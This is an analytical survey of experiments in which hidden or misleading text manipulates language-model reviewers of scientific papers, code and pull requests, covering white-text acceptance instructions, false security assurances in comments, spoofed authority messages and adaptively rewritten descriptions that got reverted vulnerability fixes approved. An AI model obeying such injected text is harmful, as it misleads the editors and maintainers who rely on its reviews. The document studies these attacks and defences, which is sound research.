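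Collu and colleagues suggest that the preprint texts failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request and lacked the imitation markers. The markers can't be essential, since the sixth text, a 155-word one from earlier research, raised the ratings without them, although by less than the researchers' own texts. Keuper's praising text had no markers either, but it was in the user's message, whereas in ChatGPT the text was inside an uploaded file. Imitation markers may make text in a file look like something the user wrote, as the position did for Keuper's text. This fits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that attacks succeed more often when the model treats outside text as user text.

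Preparation also matters. Collu and colleagues chose their wording through what they call abundant trial and error on commercial chatbots, then kept it fixed during the experiment. The researchers who hid instructions in the preprints may have had no such feedback. Comparing the two sets of texts therefore partly means comparing a careless attacker with a well-prepared one.

### From 0% to nearly 100% on one manuscript

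The largest reported rise comes from medicine. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on four versions of a urology paper, one without flaws and three with deliberate flaws in the methods, results or discussion. The hidden text, white on white, called the article excellent and recommended accepting it without revision. The study used a neutral and a strict review prompt and ran every condition 30 times, for a total of 1,440 reviews.

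With the neutral prompt, none of the three models recommended acceptance in the clean run, but all three did almost every time under attack. *Invisible Text Injection*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, reports acceptance rates of 99.2% to 100% under attack. Each model produced 120 attacked reviews (four versions with 30 runs each), so 99.2% corresponds to 119 of 120.

| Model | Average score, clean (1 to 5) | Average score, attacked | Acceptance, clean | Acceptance, attacked |
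|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 | 0% | nearly 100% |

The 0% acceptance rate for clean manuscripts reflects a demanding criterion. Claude 3 Haiku scored them 4 out of 5 but never recommended acceptance. A journal reviewer can also ask for revisions, which doesn't count as acceptance here, whereas Keuper's criterion included even a borderline accept. A model that rates a paper highly but recommends small changes would therefore raise the clean acceptance rate in Keuper's study and leave it at 0% in this one, making the attack look much more powerful here. The scores are easier to compare because they don't depend on this cut-off. They rose by 1.0 point for Claude and by 2.5 for Gemini.

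The results under the strict prompt show the same problem. Claude and Gemini still accepted every manuscript under attack. GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate stayed near 0%, but its scores rose significantly and it recommended minor revisions for every manuscript, so Choi and colleagues rightly do not count the low acceptance rate as resistance.

In the preprint's third prompt, the reviewer explicitly asked for a rejection, and the hidden text made no significant difference to the scores. So the reviewer's request can override hidden text that directly conflicts with it. This is of little practical use, since a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper doesn't need the model's verdict.

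The hidden text also made the models worse at finding flaws. The share of reviews that identified every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Almost all of this drop came from the manuscript version with flawed methods, where the share fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. For the other two versions, it was below 0.5% with or without the attack. (The 56.3% matches 152 of 270 reviews, and 270 is the number of reviews for three prompts, so these figures apparently include the runs with the rejection prompt.) The share of reviews that found at least one flaw dropped significantly only for the version with flawed results, from 74.4% to 62.2%. Gemini accounts for that entire drop. In the preprint's figures, its rate fell from 88.9% to 47.8%, so the average of the other two models rose slightly.

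The 1,440 reviews are repeated measurements of one paper from one specialty. They leave little doubt that this sentence worked on these models with this manuscript, but more runs can't show whether it would work on other papers. All three were also small, cheap models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Verdicts pushed in both directions

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate with far more manuscripts in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*. They used 180 papers on heart disease and critical care, half preprints and half published in journals. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 first reviewed each paper without an attack. The researchers then hid an instruction in white text between the abstract and the introduction, each time asking for the opposite of the model's first verdict. This design avoids the ceiling in Keuper's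 data because every verdict has room to change.

The verdict changed in 608 of 720 cases, or 84.4%. DeepSeek changed all its verdicts, Gemini 97.8%, GPT-4 82.8% and Claude 57.2%. But the models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 instructions were to reject the manuscript, which no author would want. Only the other 77 are relevant to cheating. The table below adds up the published counts for the four models. Its last column is from a third round, in which the reviewer told the model to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript.

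| Hidden text asked for | Verdict changed, ordinary request | Verdict changed, request with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection (643 cases) | 550 (85.5%) | 522 (81.2%) |
| Acceptance (77 cases) | 58 (75.3%) | 31 (40.3%) |
| Both (720 cases) | 608 (84.4%) | 553 (76.8%) |

The models accepted 89% of manuscripts in the clean run. Although the attack's headline rate was 84.4%, the 58 changes would have raised acceptance by only 8 points, to 97%, if every manuscript had contained the hidden favourable text and it had never backfired.

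Even the 75.3% is probably somewhat too high, because it measures flips against a single clean run and so includes some that happened by chance. DeepSeek, for example, rejected only 3 of 180 manuscripts, and might not have rejected the same 3 again. Chance hardly affects the rate of flips from acceptance to rejection, because models that accept around nine manuscripts in ten would rarely switch to rejection without a cause.

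In tests by Tomazini and colleagues, warning the model cut the number of successful attacks from 58 to 31 when the hidden instructions favored the paper, as a cheating author's would. Claude's fell from 15 of 32 to 3 of 32. These numbers are small, and DeepSeek contributed only three cases, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning does not meaningfully reduce susceptibility, which is true of the total, but most of that total comes from instructions to reject the paper.

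Some of the changes to rejection may also be reactions to discovering the hidden instruction rather than obedience to it. The study would count such a rejection as a success if the hidden text asked for one. With the warning, Claude noticed the hidden text in 98.8% of manuscripts and still changed 45.3% of its acceptances to rejections. Even without the warning, it showed disapproval by refusing to review 19 manuscripts because of what it called ethical violations. DeepSeek is a clearer case of obedience, since it reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts when warned and followed it in 99.4%.

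These results complicate the explanation that Collu and colleagues offer for their null result. Tomazini and colleagues' texts also contradicted the reviewer's request, by telling the model to ignore either the strengths or the weaknesses, and had no imitation markers. GPT-4 nevertheless changed 25 of 27 rejections to acceptances and 124 of 153 acceptances to rejections. Chance could explain some of the changed rejections but not the changed acceptances, so a blunt command can evidently control a review by some models. The two studies' results may differ because of the model, the file format (Word rather than PDF) or the position of the text, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

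### Weak effects on 400 papers

In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects. They chose 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers from each year between 2021 and 2024. They hid several sentences urging strong acceptance on every page, in small white type. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

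GPT-4o mini was the most susceptible. It rated twice as many ICLR papers 7 out of 10 as in the clean run, and it gave five ratings of 8, up from none. Gemini 1.5 Flash also rated the ICLR papers higher, with 17 more ratings of 7 and 32 fewer ratings of 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings did not noticeably increase. The attack backfired once, when GPT-4o mini detected the hidden text and rated the paper 1 because of it.

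Two of these models also appear in the study by Choi and colleagues, where their acceptance rates rose from 0% to nearly 100%. The results differ most for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest increase in that study and none in Bonifazi and colleagues' study. The wording of the hidden text and the choice of papers may explain the difference. A single sentence with a specific verdict may work better than several sentences of encouragement, and a result from one urology manuscript may not carry over to 400 machine learning papers. Strict prompting can't fully explain the difference. Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to be rigorous and keep to the conference's acceptance rate, but in Choi and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores rose even more under a strict prompt than under a neutral one. It is also unlikely that the model never received the hidden text. Some software reads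 a PDF as an image and misses white text, but Gemini 1.5 Flash responded to the same files.

In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) also report high rates, from 5,600 trials with ChatGPT and Gemini. They tested several kinds of hidden instruction in NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These rates are weak evidence of how many more papers would be accepted, because they only measure whether the models followed the instructions. They also found that text near the beginning of a paper had more influence than later text. This may have helped Keuper's attack, which was placed before the paper, and hurt the preprint text that Collu and colleagues first placed at the end.

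### How generous the models are without an attack

Keuper considers the leniency of LLM reviewers a more important finding than the attack itself. Seven of the ten models accepted between 54% and 99% of papers, despite the instruction that ICLR accepts fewer than 25%. Keuper argues that authors don't need to cheat, because an LLM will probably give them a favourable review anyway. This holds if they only need an acceptance. But if most papers get favourable reviews, a favourable review no longer distinguishes one paper from another, and an author who can raise a score from 8 to 10 still gains an advantage.

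Models were also generous in other clean runs. GPT-4o gave an average score of nearly 8 out of 10 to papers that ICLR had rejected. In Tomazini and colleagues' study, initial acceptance rates ranged from 82.2% for Claude to 98.3% for DeepSeek. Half of those manuscripts had already passed peer review, so a high acceptance rate for that half is not an error. For the preprints alone, the range was 71.1% to 97.8%.

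Bonifazi and colleagues found that the models generally scored papers lower than human reviewers did, the opposite of Keuper's result. Human reviewers gave the ICLR papers an average of 5.70, compared with 5.53 from GPT-4o mini, 4.50 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.38 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The NeurIPS papers showed the same pattern, except that GPT-4o mini's average was slightly above the human one (5.50 against 5.42). The choice of papers and human scores explains part of the difference from Keuper's results. Half of the 400 papers had been accepted, about twice the usual proportion at ICLR, and the human scores were recorded after authors had responded to reviewers, whereas Keuper used scores from before that stage. Both choices tend to raise the human average. The prompt was also harsher, since the models were told to reject any paper that was unsound, poorly presented or lacking in originality.

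How leniently LLM reviewers rate papers depends on the model, the prompt and the rating scale. By changing these, a researcher can get an acceptance rate of 0% or 99% for papers without hidden instructions.

Even without hidden text, the models' verdicts are also a poor guide to a paper's quality. Bonifazi and colleagues compared the scores of accepted and rejected papers for each conference and year. Human scores differed significantly in all eight comparisons, but the models' scores did so in only 9 of 24. In Tomazini and colleagues' study, the models agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance. If a model can't tell a good paper from a bad one, a changed verdict shows that the hidden text controlled the review, but not that a bad paper replaced a good one.

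The table below compares the studies by what each one counted. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, except possibly the chatbots in Torrielli and colleagues' trials, whose versions are not specified here.

| Study | Model | Clean run | Under attack | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | Ratings of borderline accept or better |
| Keuper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | Ratings of borderline accept or better |
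| Collu and colleagues, preprint text | GPT-4o | 8.3 and 8.0 | 8.7 and 8.0 | Average rating out of 10 for two papers |
| Collu and colleagues, own texts | GPT-4o | 7.93 | 9.79 and 9.01 | Average rating out of 10 for 26 papers |
| Choi and colleagues | Three small models | 0% | Nearly 100% | Recommendations to accept, excluding revisions |
| Tomazini and colleagues | Four models | 0% by design | 75.3% | Rejections changed to acceptances |
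| Bonifazi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | No rating above 7 | Five ratings of 8 | Rating out of 10 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 (ICLR average) | No noticeable increase | Rating out of 10 |
| Torrielli and colleagues | ChatGPT and Gemini | Not comparable | 78% and 86% | Hidden instructions followed |

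## Misleading comments and framing in code review

Injected text might have less influence on a model that looks for flaws in code than on one that reviews papers, because whether code has a flaw is a matter of fact, while a paper's merit is a matter of judgement. Experiments with fixed attacks give conflicting results. In one, misleading comments made no significant difference to eight models. In another, a false assurance cut one model's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%. In a third, false claims of authority got about nine in ten proposed changes approved.

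### Eight models and 100 short programs

Thornton wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long. Each contains one vulnerability, and together they cover 91 types. He then prepared versions of each program with identical code and different comments. For the main attack, he added comments falsely claiming, for instance, that a security team had approved the code or that another system filtered out dangerous input.

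Eight models looked for vulnerabilities in the programs with and without these comments. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the answer contained at least one keyword from a list for that flaw. He compared the two conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the programs on which a model's verdict changed. If the comments have no effect, changes in either direction should be about equally common. The test gives the probability (p), under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

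| Model | Flaws found, bare code | Flaws found, misleading comments | Change in miss rate (points) | Newly missed | Newly found | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | +1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | +1.1 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 0.0 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | −4.0 | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | +4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
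| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | +1.0 | 12 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | −2.0 | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | −5.0 | 12 | 17 | 0.46 |

None of the changes came close to statistical significance. The ceiling that hid some effects in the peer-review studies can't explain this, because detection has plenty of room to fall when a model finds 90% of flaws. Truthful comments also had little influence, and those that openly warned of the flaw raised detection in the five commercial models (the first five in the table) by at most 3 points over bare code. Subtler false comments, such as one describing an unsafe database query as safe, lowered detection in all five models, but only by about 1 to 4 points.

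The experiment could still have missed a small effect. Thornton considers a 5-point rise in the miss rate large enough to matter in practice. But if the comments had made a model miss five flaws it otherwise caught, without helping it catch any others, p would have been 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The three open models each changed their verdicts on 22 to 29 programs, so their miss rates would have had to rise by 11 to 13 points for the change to be statistically significant.

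Thornton ran each condition once. He argues that further runs would mostly give the same verdicts because he used a setting with little randomness. The open models' results raise some doubt about this. Their verdicts changed often and almost equally in both directions, so either the comments pushed verdicts both ways or the models were inconsistent. A second run on the code without comments would have shown how many verdicts change through inconsistency alone.

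The scoring could also hide successful attacks. A model misled by a false comment might write that the code is safe from SQL injection, and if "SQL injection" is on the keyword list, this answer counts as a detection. Bare code has no comment for the model to repeat, so this error doesn't cancel out between the two versions, although Thornton argues that scoring errors do because he used the same keywords for both. He manually checked 74 answers and found one such repetition among 14 answers to more elaborate comments, but he gives no separate rate for the main attack.

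Thornton tested these more elaborate comments on only the first 30 of the 100 programs. They included invented review records with named reviewers, long and accurate comments on harmless parts of the code, and false safety arguments that cited real standards. Detection was 2 to 11 points higher than on the bare versions of all 100 programs, but that comparison is biased because the first 30 include no Java programs, in which the models found the fewest flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 30 flaws in the bare code. Thornton acknowledges the bias and concludes that elaborate comments work no better than simple ones. His evidence is thin, because the flaws that are easiest to find are probably also the hardest to hide.

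The attacker in this experiment was fairly restrained. Thornton left out blatant commands to ignore earlier instructions because a human reviewer would notice them, although his published example of the main attack ends with a request not to report the flaw. He also wrote all the comments in advance, whereas the attacking agent in *ALIBI* (2026) revised its comments using the detector's feedback, which increased its success.

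### Defences, and whether to remove comments

The simplest defence that Thornton tested was a warning in the prompt to treat all comments as untrusted. Across the five commercial models, the misleading comments caused 14 new misses with the standard prompt and 4 with the warning. They caused 10 with a prompt that prescribed a fixed method for tracing data through the program. Thornton thinks this method made the models less likely to notice flaws that didn't fit it, such as race conditions, which depend on the timing of operations.

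He then tested four automated defences on four of the commercial models. The first removes all comments before the review. The second reviews the code once with comments and once without, and combines the findings. The third runs static analysis, a pattern search like CodeQL's, and asks the model to check each result. The fourth searches the comments for suspicious phrases and warns the model about them.

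| Defence | All four models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Sonar Pro | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | – |
| Comments removed | 93.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Two reviews | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
| Static analysis results | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |
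| Warnings about comments | 95.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |

The first row is not a fair baseline for the others. Detection was 2.6 points higher with the warnings about comments than without a defence, even though the warnings recovered none of the earlier misses. This is probably because the defence tests used an easier mix of programs. Their percentages match 290 runs per model, which is what Thornton would get from two kinds of comment on all 100 programs and three kinds on the easy 30. The first row covers only the main attack. If the warnings made no difference, 95.1% is a better baseline. Against that baseline, static analysis results raised detection by about 2 points, and removing comments lowered it by about 2.

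DeepSeek Chat lost the most when Thornton removed the comments. Its detection rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0%, the same as its rate on bare code. He explains that weaker models depend on the context in comments, and he advises against removing them. But the comments in these tests were deliberately misleading, so accurate documentation is unlikely to have been the main help. Thornton suggests that some attacks may backfire because a comment that denies a danger also names it and shows the model where to look. The keyword scoring may also have contributed to the difference. The 4-point difference is the same one that his own test found to be compatible with chance (p = 0.22), so it is weak support for general advice.

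Thornton recommends giving models static analysis results as the best defence. He had confirmed that static analysis tools could detect the flaw in every program, so these results would normally have included the right answer. Even so, the models found fewer than half of the flaws they had previously missed. The tools also miss some flaws in real code. Thornton didn't measure false alarms for any defence, and a defence that makes a model report more problems everywhere would look effective on programs that all contain a flaw.

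### A false assurance in the task prompt

Alexopoulos and colleagues did include code without the known flaw. Their first experiment, which came before their attacks on the review tools Claude Code and CodeRabbit, used 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched files from open-source projects. The files contain PHP, JavaScript or C code and have a median length of 707 lines, while the median fix is only 5 lines long, so the task is much harder than finding a flaw in one of Thornton's short programs.

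Six models judged each file with five versions of the task prompt. One was neutral, two suggested that the file had a vulnerability (one weakly, one strongly), and two suggested that it had none (again, one weakly and one strongly). The strong assurance that the file had none stated that specific types of vulnerability were absent. The table shows how often the models flagged files as vulnerable with the neutral prompt and with that one. The rates for patched files are calculated from the published shares of those files that the models did not flag.

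| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, assured | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, assured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
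| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The false assurance lowered detection in every model, and the drop was statistically significant in all but Claude Opus 4.5. These results are not success rates for prompt injection, because the researchers put the assurance in the task prompt, which a model has good reason to trust. Someone who submits code can change only the code and its accompanying text. A human reviewer might also look less carefully if a manager said a file was safe. Alexopoulos and colleagues present the experiment as a study of the models' tendencies, and they separately tested text that an attacker could control.

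The rates for patched files also affect how to interpret the largest drop. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the patched ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups. With the false assurance, it flagged almost nothing in either group. The assurance therefore made the model flag far fewer files but had little effect on its ability to tell vulnerable files from patched ones.

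The gap between vulnerable and patched files grew for all six models when they received the assurance, including from 8 to 18 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2 to 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The assurance probably made the models demand stronger evidence before flagging a file. This removed many false alarms along with some correct detections.

Two of the researchers also read the models' reasons for flagging vulnerable files and compared them with the actual fixes. With the neutral prompt, the share of incorrect reasons ranged from 46.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A file could therefore count as a detection even if the model had flagged an unrelated problem. With the strong assurance, the share of correct reasons rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

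Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives the share of vulnerable files in which a model identified the actual flaw. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was about 52% with the neutral prompt and 55% with the assurance. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 41% and 44%, so Sonnet seems to have identified the real flaws about as often with either prompt, even though its detection rate fell by 22 points. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, flagged only 9 vulnerable files after the assurance and gave the correct reason for 8 of them, which is 3.2% of the total.

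The researchers checked 240 flags on patched files by hand and found that 75% were false alarms, while the rest pointed to genuine bugs unrelated to the known vulnerability. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of genuine bugs was 57.5%. False alarms most often came from overlooking a safety check in the code or making false claims about what the code does.

A milder assurance had a large effect on only two models. It lowered detection by 23.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 53.8 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by less than 2 points for the other four. Haiku seems sensitive to wording in general, since its detection rate also fell by 24.7 points when the prompt weakly suggested that the file did contain a vulnerability.

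### Notices to AI reviewers in malicious scripts

Some attackers already use comments to mislead automated reviewers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers run small programs called Workers on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script, found in March 2026, in which an attacker used thousands of lines of comments in many languages to assure AI reviewers that the code was harmless.

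The company's researchers then inserted similar comments into 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already blocked. About half were phishing pages, and most of the others disguised internet traffic. Seven models, which the company does not name, judged each script as malicious or benign. The researchers tested 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 comments in random places, and report 18,400 calls in total. (Seven models, 23 versions and 100 scripts would make only 16,100.)

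| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier model 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier model 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper model 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper model 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper model 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper model 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

The average detection rate of the seven models was 68% without added comments, 67% with 20 comments and 75% with 1,000. Large numbers of comments raised detection in five of the seven models because the repeated assurances looked suspicious. With 1,000 comments, one of the cheaper models flagged 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian.

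The attack had a large effect on only one model, the first cheaper one, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments. This model had the smallest input limit, 376 KB, while 33 of the scripts were over 3 MB. To flag 90 scripts, it must have flagged at least 23 of those 33, although it could read only a fraction of each. It may have recognised something in these fragments or been suspicious of most scripts. The test included no harmless scripts, so there is no way to tell whether the comments hid real evidence or just made the model less suspicious.

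Cloudflare also reports that comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file, a range it calls the "bypass zone". Models flagged 53.3% of scripts in this range, compared with 67.3% of the originals. When comments made up more than a quarter of the file, models flagged about 98% or more. But files in the under-1% range are usually large, and the models did badly on large files even without added comments.

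| File size | Scripts | Detection, no added comments | Detection, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed the detection rate by about 7 points at most, and that largest change comes from a group of only three scripts. The original scripts over 100 KB have an average detection rate of about 51%, calculated from the table, so a group made up mostly of these scripts would score close to 53.3% even without misleading comments. File size seems to be the main cause of the bypass zone. Comments may still help the attacker a little in the largest files, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%.

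An attacker would gain far more by burying malicious code in a large amount of harmless code. Such a file may exceed the model's input limit, and Cloudflare found that models often missed the malicious code even when the whole file fit. With 1,000 comments, some frontier models also gave garbled answers or refused to answer, which could help an attacker if the surrounding software blocks a script only after a clear verdict.

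Thornton advises against removing comments before the review. Cloudflare recommends it and calls it highly effective, but reports no separate test of it. Cloudflare's results without added comments suggest that removal would have helped the first cheaper model, made little difference to the average with 20 comments, and lowered the average with 1,000. The two tasks also differ. An honest programmer's comments can help a reviewer understand code with an accidental flaw, but comments by someone deliberately hiding malicious code deserve no trust.

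### Approving a change

In all of these experiments, the model had to say whether code was vulnerable or malicious. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether the model would approve a proposed change. They used GPT-5 to generate 100 pull requests, each with existing code, proposed changes, commit messages and comments. The model being tested wrote review comments, labelled each as optional or as something the author must fix, and then decided whether to approve the change.

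The researchers tested five simple attacks, which either only gave the model a command or added a trick, such as falsely stating that the original task was complete. A sixth attack, "authority spoofing", imitated a message from someone with power over the decision, such as a senior engineer. The table shows the share of changes each model approved.

| Model | No attack | Five simple attacks | False authority | Net change with false authority |
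|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 29–34% | 87% | +74 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 51–57% | 91% | +82 |
| Apertus 8B | 12% | 42–47% | 87% | +75 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 11% | 45–50% | 89% | +78 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 10% | 44–49% | 88% | +78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26% | 71–80% | 94% | +68 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 27–34% | 89% | +62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 30–41% | 86% | +59 |

The two GPT models mostly resisted the simple attacks. A bare command had no effect on GPT-4o and raised GPT-4.1's approval rate by 3 points. But false authority worked about as well on both as on the small open models, and it also worked on newer models. Averaged over code review and three other tasks (reviewing papers, screening job applicants and summarising emails), it raised the success rate from 8% without an attack to 61% on GPT-5.6, and from 10% to 98% on Qwen3.5 9B.

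The attack contains orders as well as the false claim its name suggests. In the paper-review version, which Liu and colleagues publish in full, the supposed conference chair praises the paper, announces its acceptance, demands a high score several times, answers possible objections in advance, and threatens to treat any other review as invalid. The simple attacks are one to three short sentences long, so this attack's higher success rate could come from its extra length, the reasons it gives, the repetition or the threat, as well as from the claim of authority.

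In the code review task, false authority succeeded more often when it appeared later in the code, with rates of 53% on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. The high rates were not limited to artificial code. On real pull requests from GitHub, the approval rate was 26% without an attack, between 60% and 100% with the simple attacks and 100% with false authority.

Success also depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. In results that appear to come from Qwen3 8B, a bare command to approve the change succeeded 75% of the time, and a command to make no review comments succeeded 97% of the time. A command to make only optional comments never succeeded, although false authority achieved that goal every time.

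Basic defences hardly helped. Warning the model, marking the boundaries of the outside material or repeating the task after that material left the approval rate under false authority at 92% or 93%, compared with 94% without a defence. A system that detects, locates and deletes the injected text halved the rate to 47%, but its detector also flagged 54% of the harmless pull requests. Another detector, PIShield, flagged no harmless pull requests on the code review task and missed 13% of the attacks.

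The table below sets these results beside those of the other experiments.

| Study | Location of the misleading text | Outcome | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton, main attack | Code comments | Model names the flaw | 53–96% | 58–94% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, strong assurance | Task prompt | Model flags a vulnerable file | 68–97% | 4–89% |
| Cloudflare, 20 comments | Code comments | Model flags a malicious script | 59–90% | 64–75% |
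| Liu and colleagues, false authority | Pull request | Model approves the change | 9–27% | 86–94% |

Thornton's comments and the false authority texts both cite made-up expert approval, yet the comments had almost no measurable effect and the texts raised approval rates by 59 to 82 points. One reason is that the studies define a successful attack differently. Liu and colleagues count every approval as a success, without checking whether the change contains a real flaw, so a counted approval can be a reasonable verdict on a sound change or come with a correct warning. In Thornton's experiment, the attack succeeds only if the model fails to mention a specific flaw that is visible in a few dozen lines of code.

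The outcome can't explain everything, though. In another test, Liu and colleagues combined their three goals in one text, and in 65% of code reviews the model approved the change without commenting. Without an attack, models almost always commented. So a forceful text can also stop a model from reporting problems, at least when it includes an explicit instruction to do so. Thornton's comments, by contrast, mostly made claims about the code without telling the model what to conclude.

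The input format may also have helped the attacker. Liu and colleagues put the pull request in the user's message for the GPT and Qwen models, so a model could mistake an instruction in it for the user's own, as with the text that Keuper placed in front of papers. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason that Liu and colleagues' results differ from Thornton's. Six of their eight models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but false authority also worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

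## Attackers who revise their text

Thornton wrote his misleading comments in advance, and they had no significant effect. An attacker with a private copy of the reviewer can instead read its objections and rewrite the text. Two studies of code review tried both approaches on the same targets. In their main experiments, fixed text almost always failed, while revised text got past the reviewer in more than 90% of cases. Revising also gives the attacker many attempts, which explains part of this gap.

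### Old flaws in new pull requests

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, followed their framing experiment with attacks on two working review tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, can be set up to review every pull request in a project. CodeRabbit is a specialised commercial service whose internals are hidden from users. The researchers prepared changes that undid the fixes for 33 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects that use one of these tools. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes and CodeRabbit the other 16, all in isolated copies of the projects.

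The setting should favour the defender, because each project's history contains the original fix and often an explanation of the danger. In the clean run, the description listed the changed files and nothing else. The tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes and approved the other four.

For the fixed attack, the researchers used templates with three kinds of claim: that experts had written the change, that it was known to be correct, and that it improved security. They tried eight combinations on each change, for 264 tests in all. Only one test produced a better outcome for the attacker than the clean run, and that result did not replicate.

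Some of the templates backfired in an earlier version of the experiment, which used only Claude Code, by making the agent reject the one change it had approved in the clean run. In 12 of the other 16 cases, the agent flagged that the code contradicted the stated purpose. It also treated claims of expertise as suspicious, and one review included the line "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

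False authority was far more successful in LongPIBench, but the attack text there also contained direct orders, and the code changes did not have to contain a real flaw. Here, every change removed a real protection, and Claude Code could search the project's files and history for evidence. An unsupported claim is probably less persuasive when the reviewer can check it against the code.

For the adaptive attack, a language model wrote a description that argued for the change on technical grounds. After each rejection, it rewrote the description to answer the reviewer's objections, up to ten times. The first description succeeded for 15 of the 33 changes, and revision raised the total to 32, with the one failure against CodeRabbit. In one case, the final description included a bogus mathematical proof that the vulnerability could not exist, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out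 of 10.

The headline rate of 97% (32 of 33) includes the four changes that passed without an attack. The net change is therefore 28 of 33, or 85 percentage points. The flip rate is 28 of the other 29, also 97%.

An approval in this experiment doesn't guarantee a working exploit. A project may have added other protections since the original fix, so undoing the fix may not bring the vulnerability back. The researchers also didn't test human reviewers. In an earlier version of the paper, they said their descriptions would certainly make people suspicious.

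### Feedback or more attempts

A tool that gives slightly different answers each time might eventually approve a bad change even if the description stays the same. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first had the tools review each of the 29 rejected changes ten more times with the neutral description. Only 18 of these 290 reviews ended in approval, and 25 of the changes were never approved.

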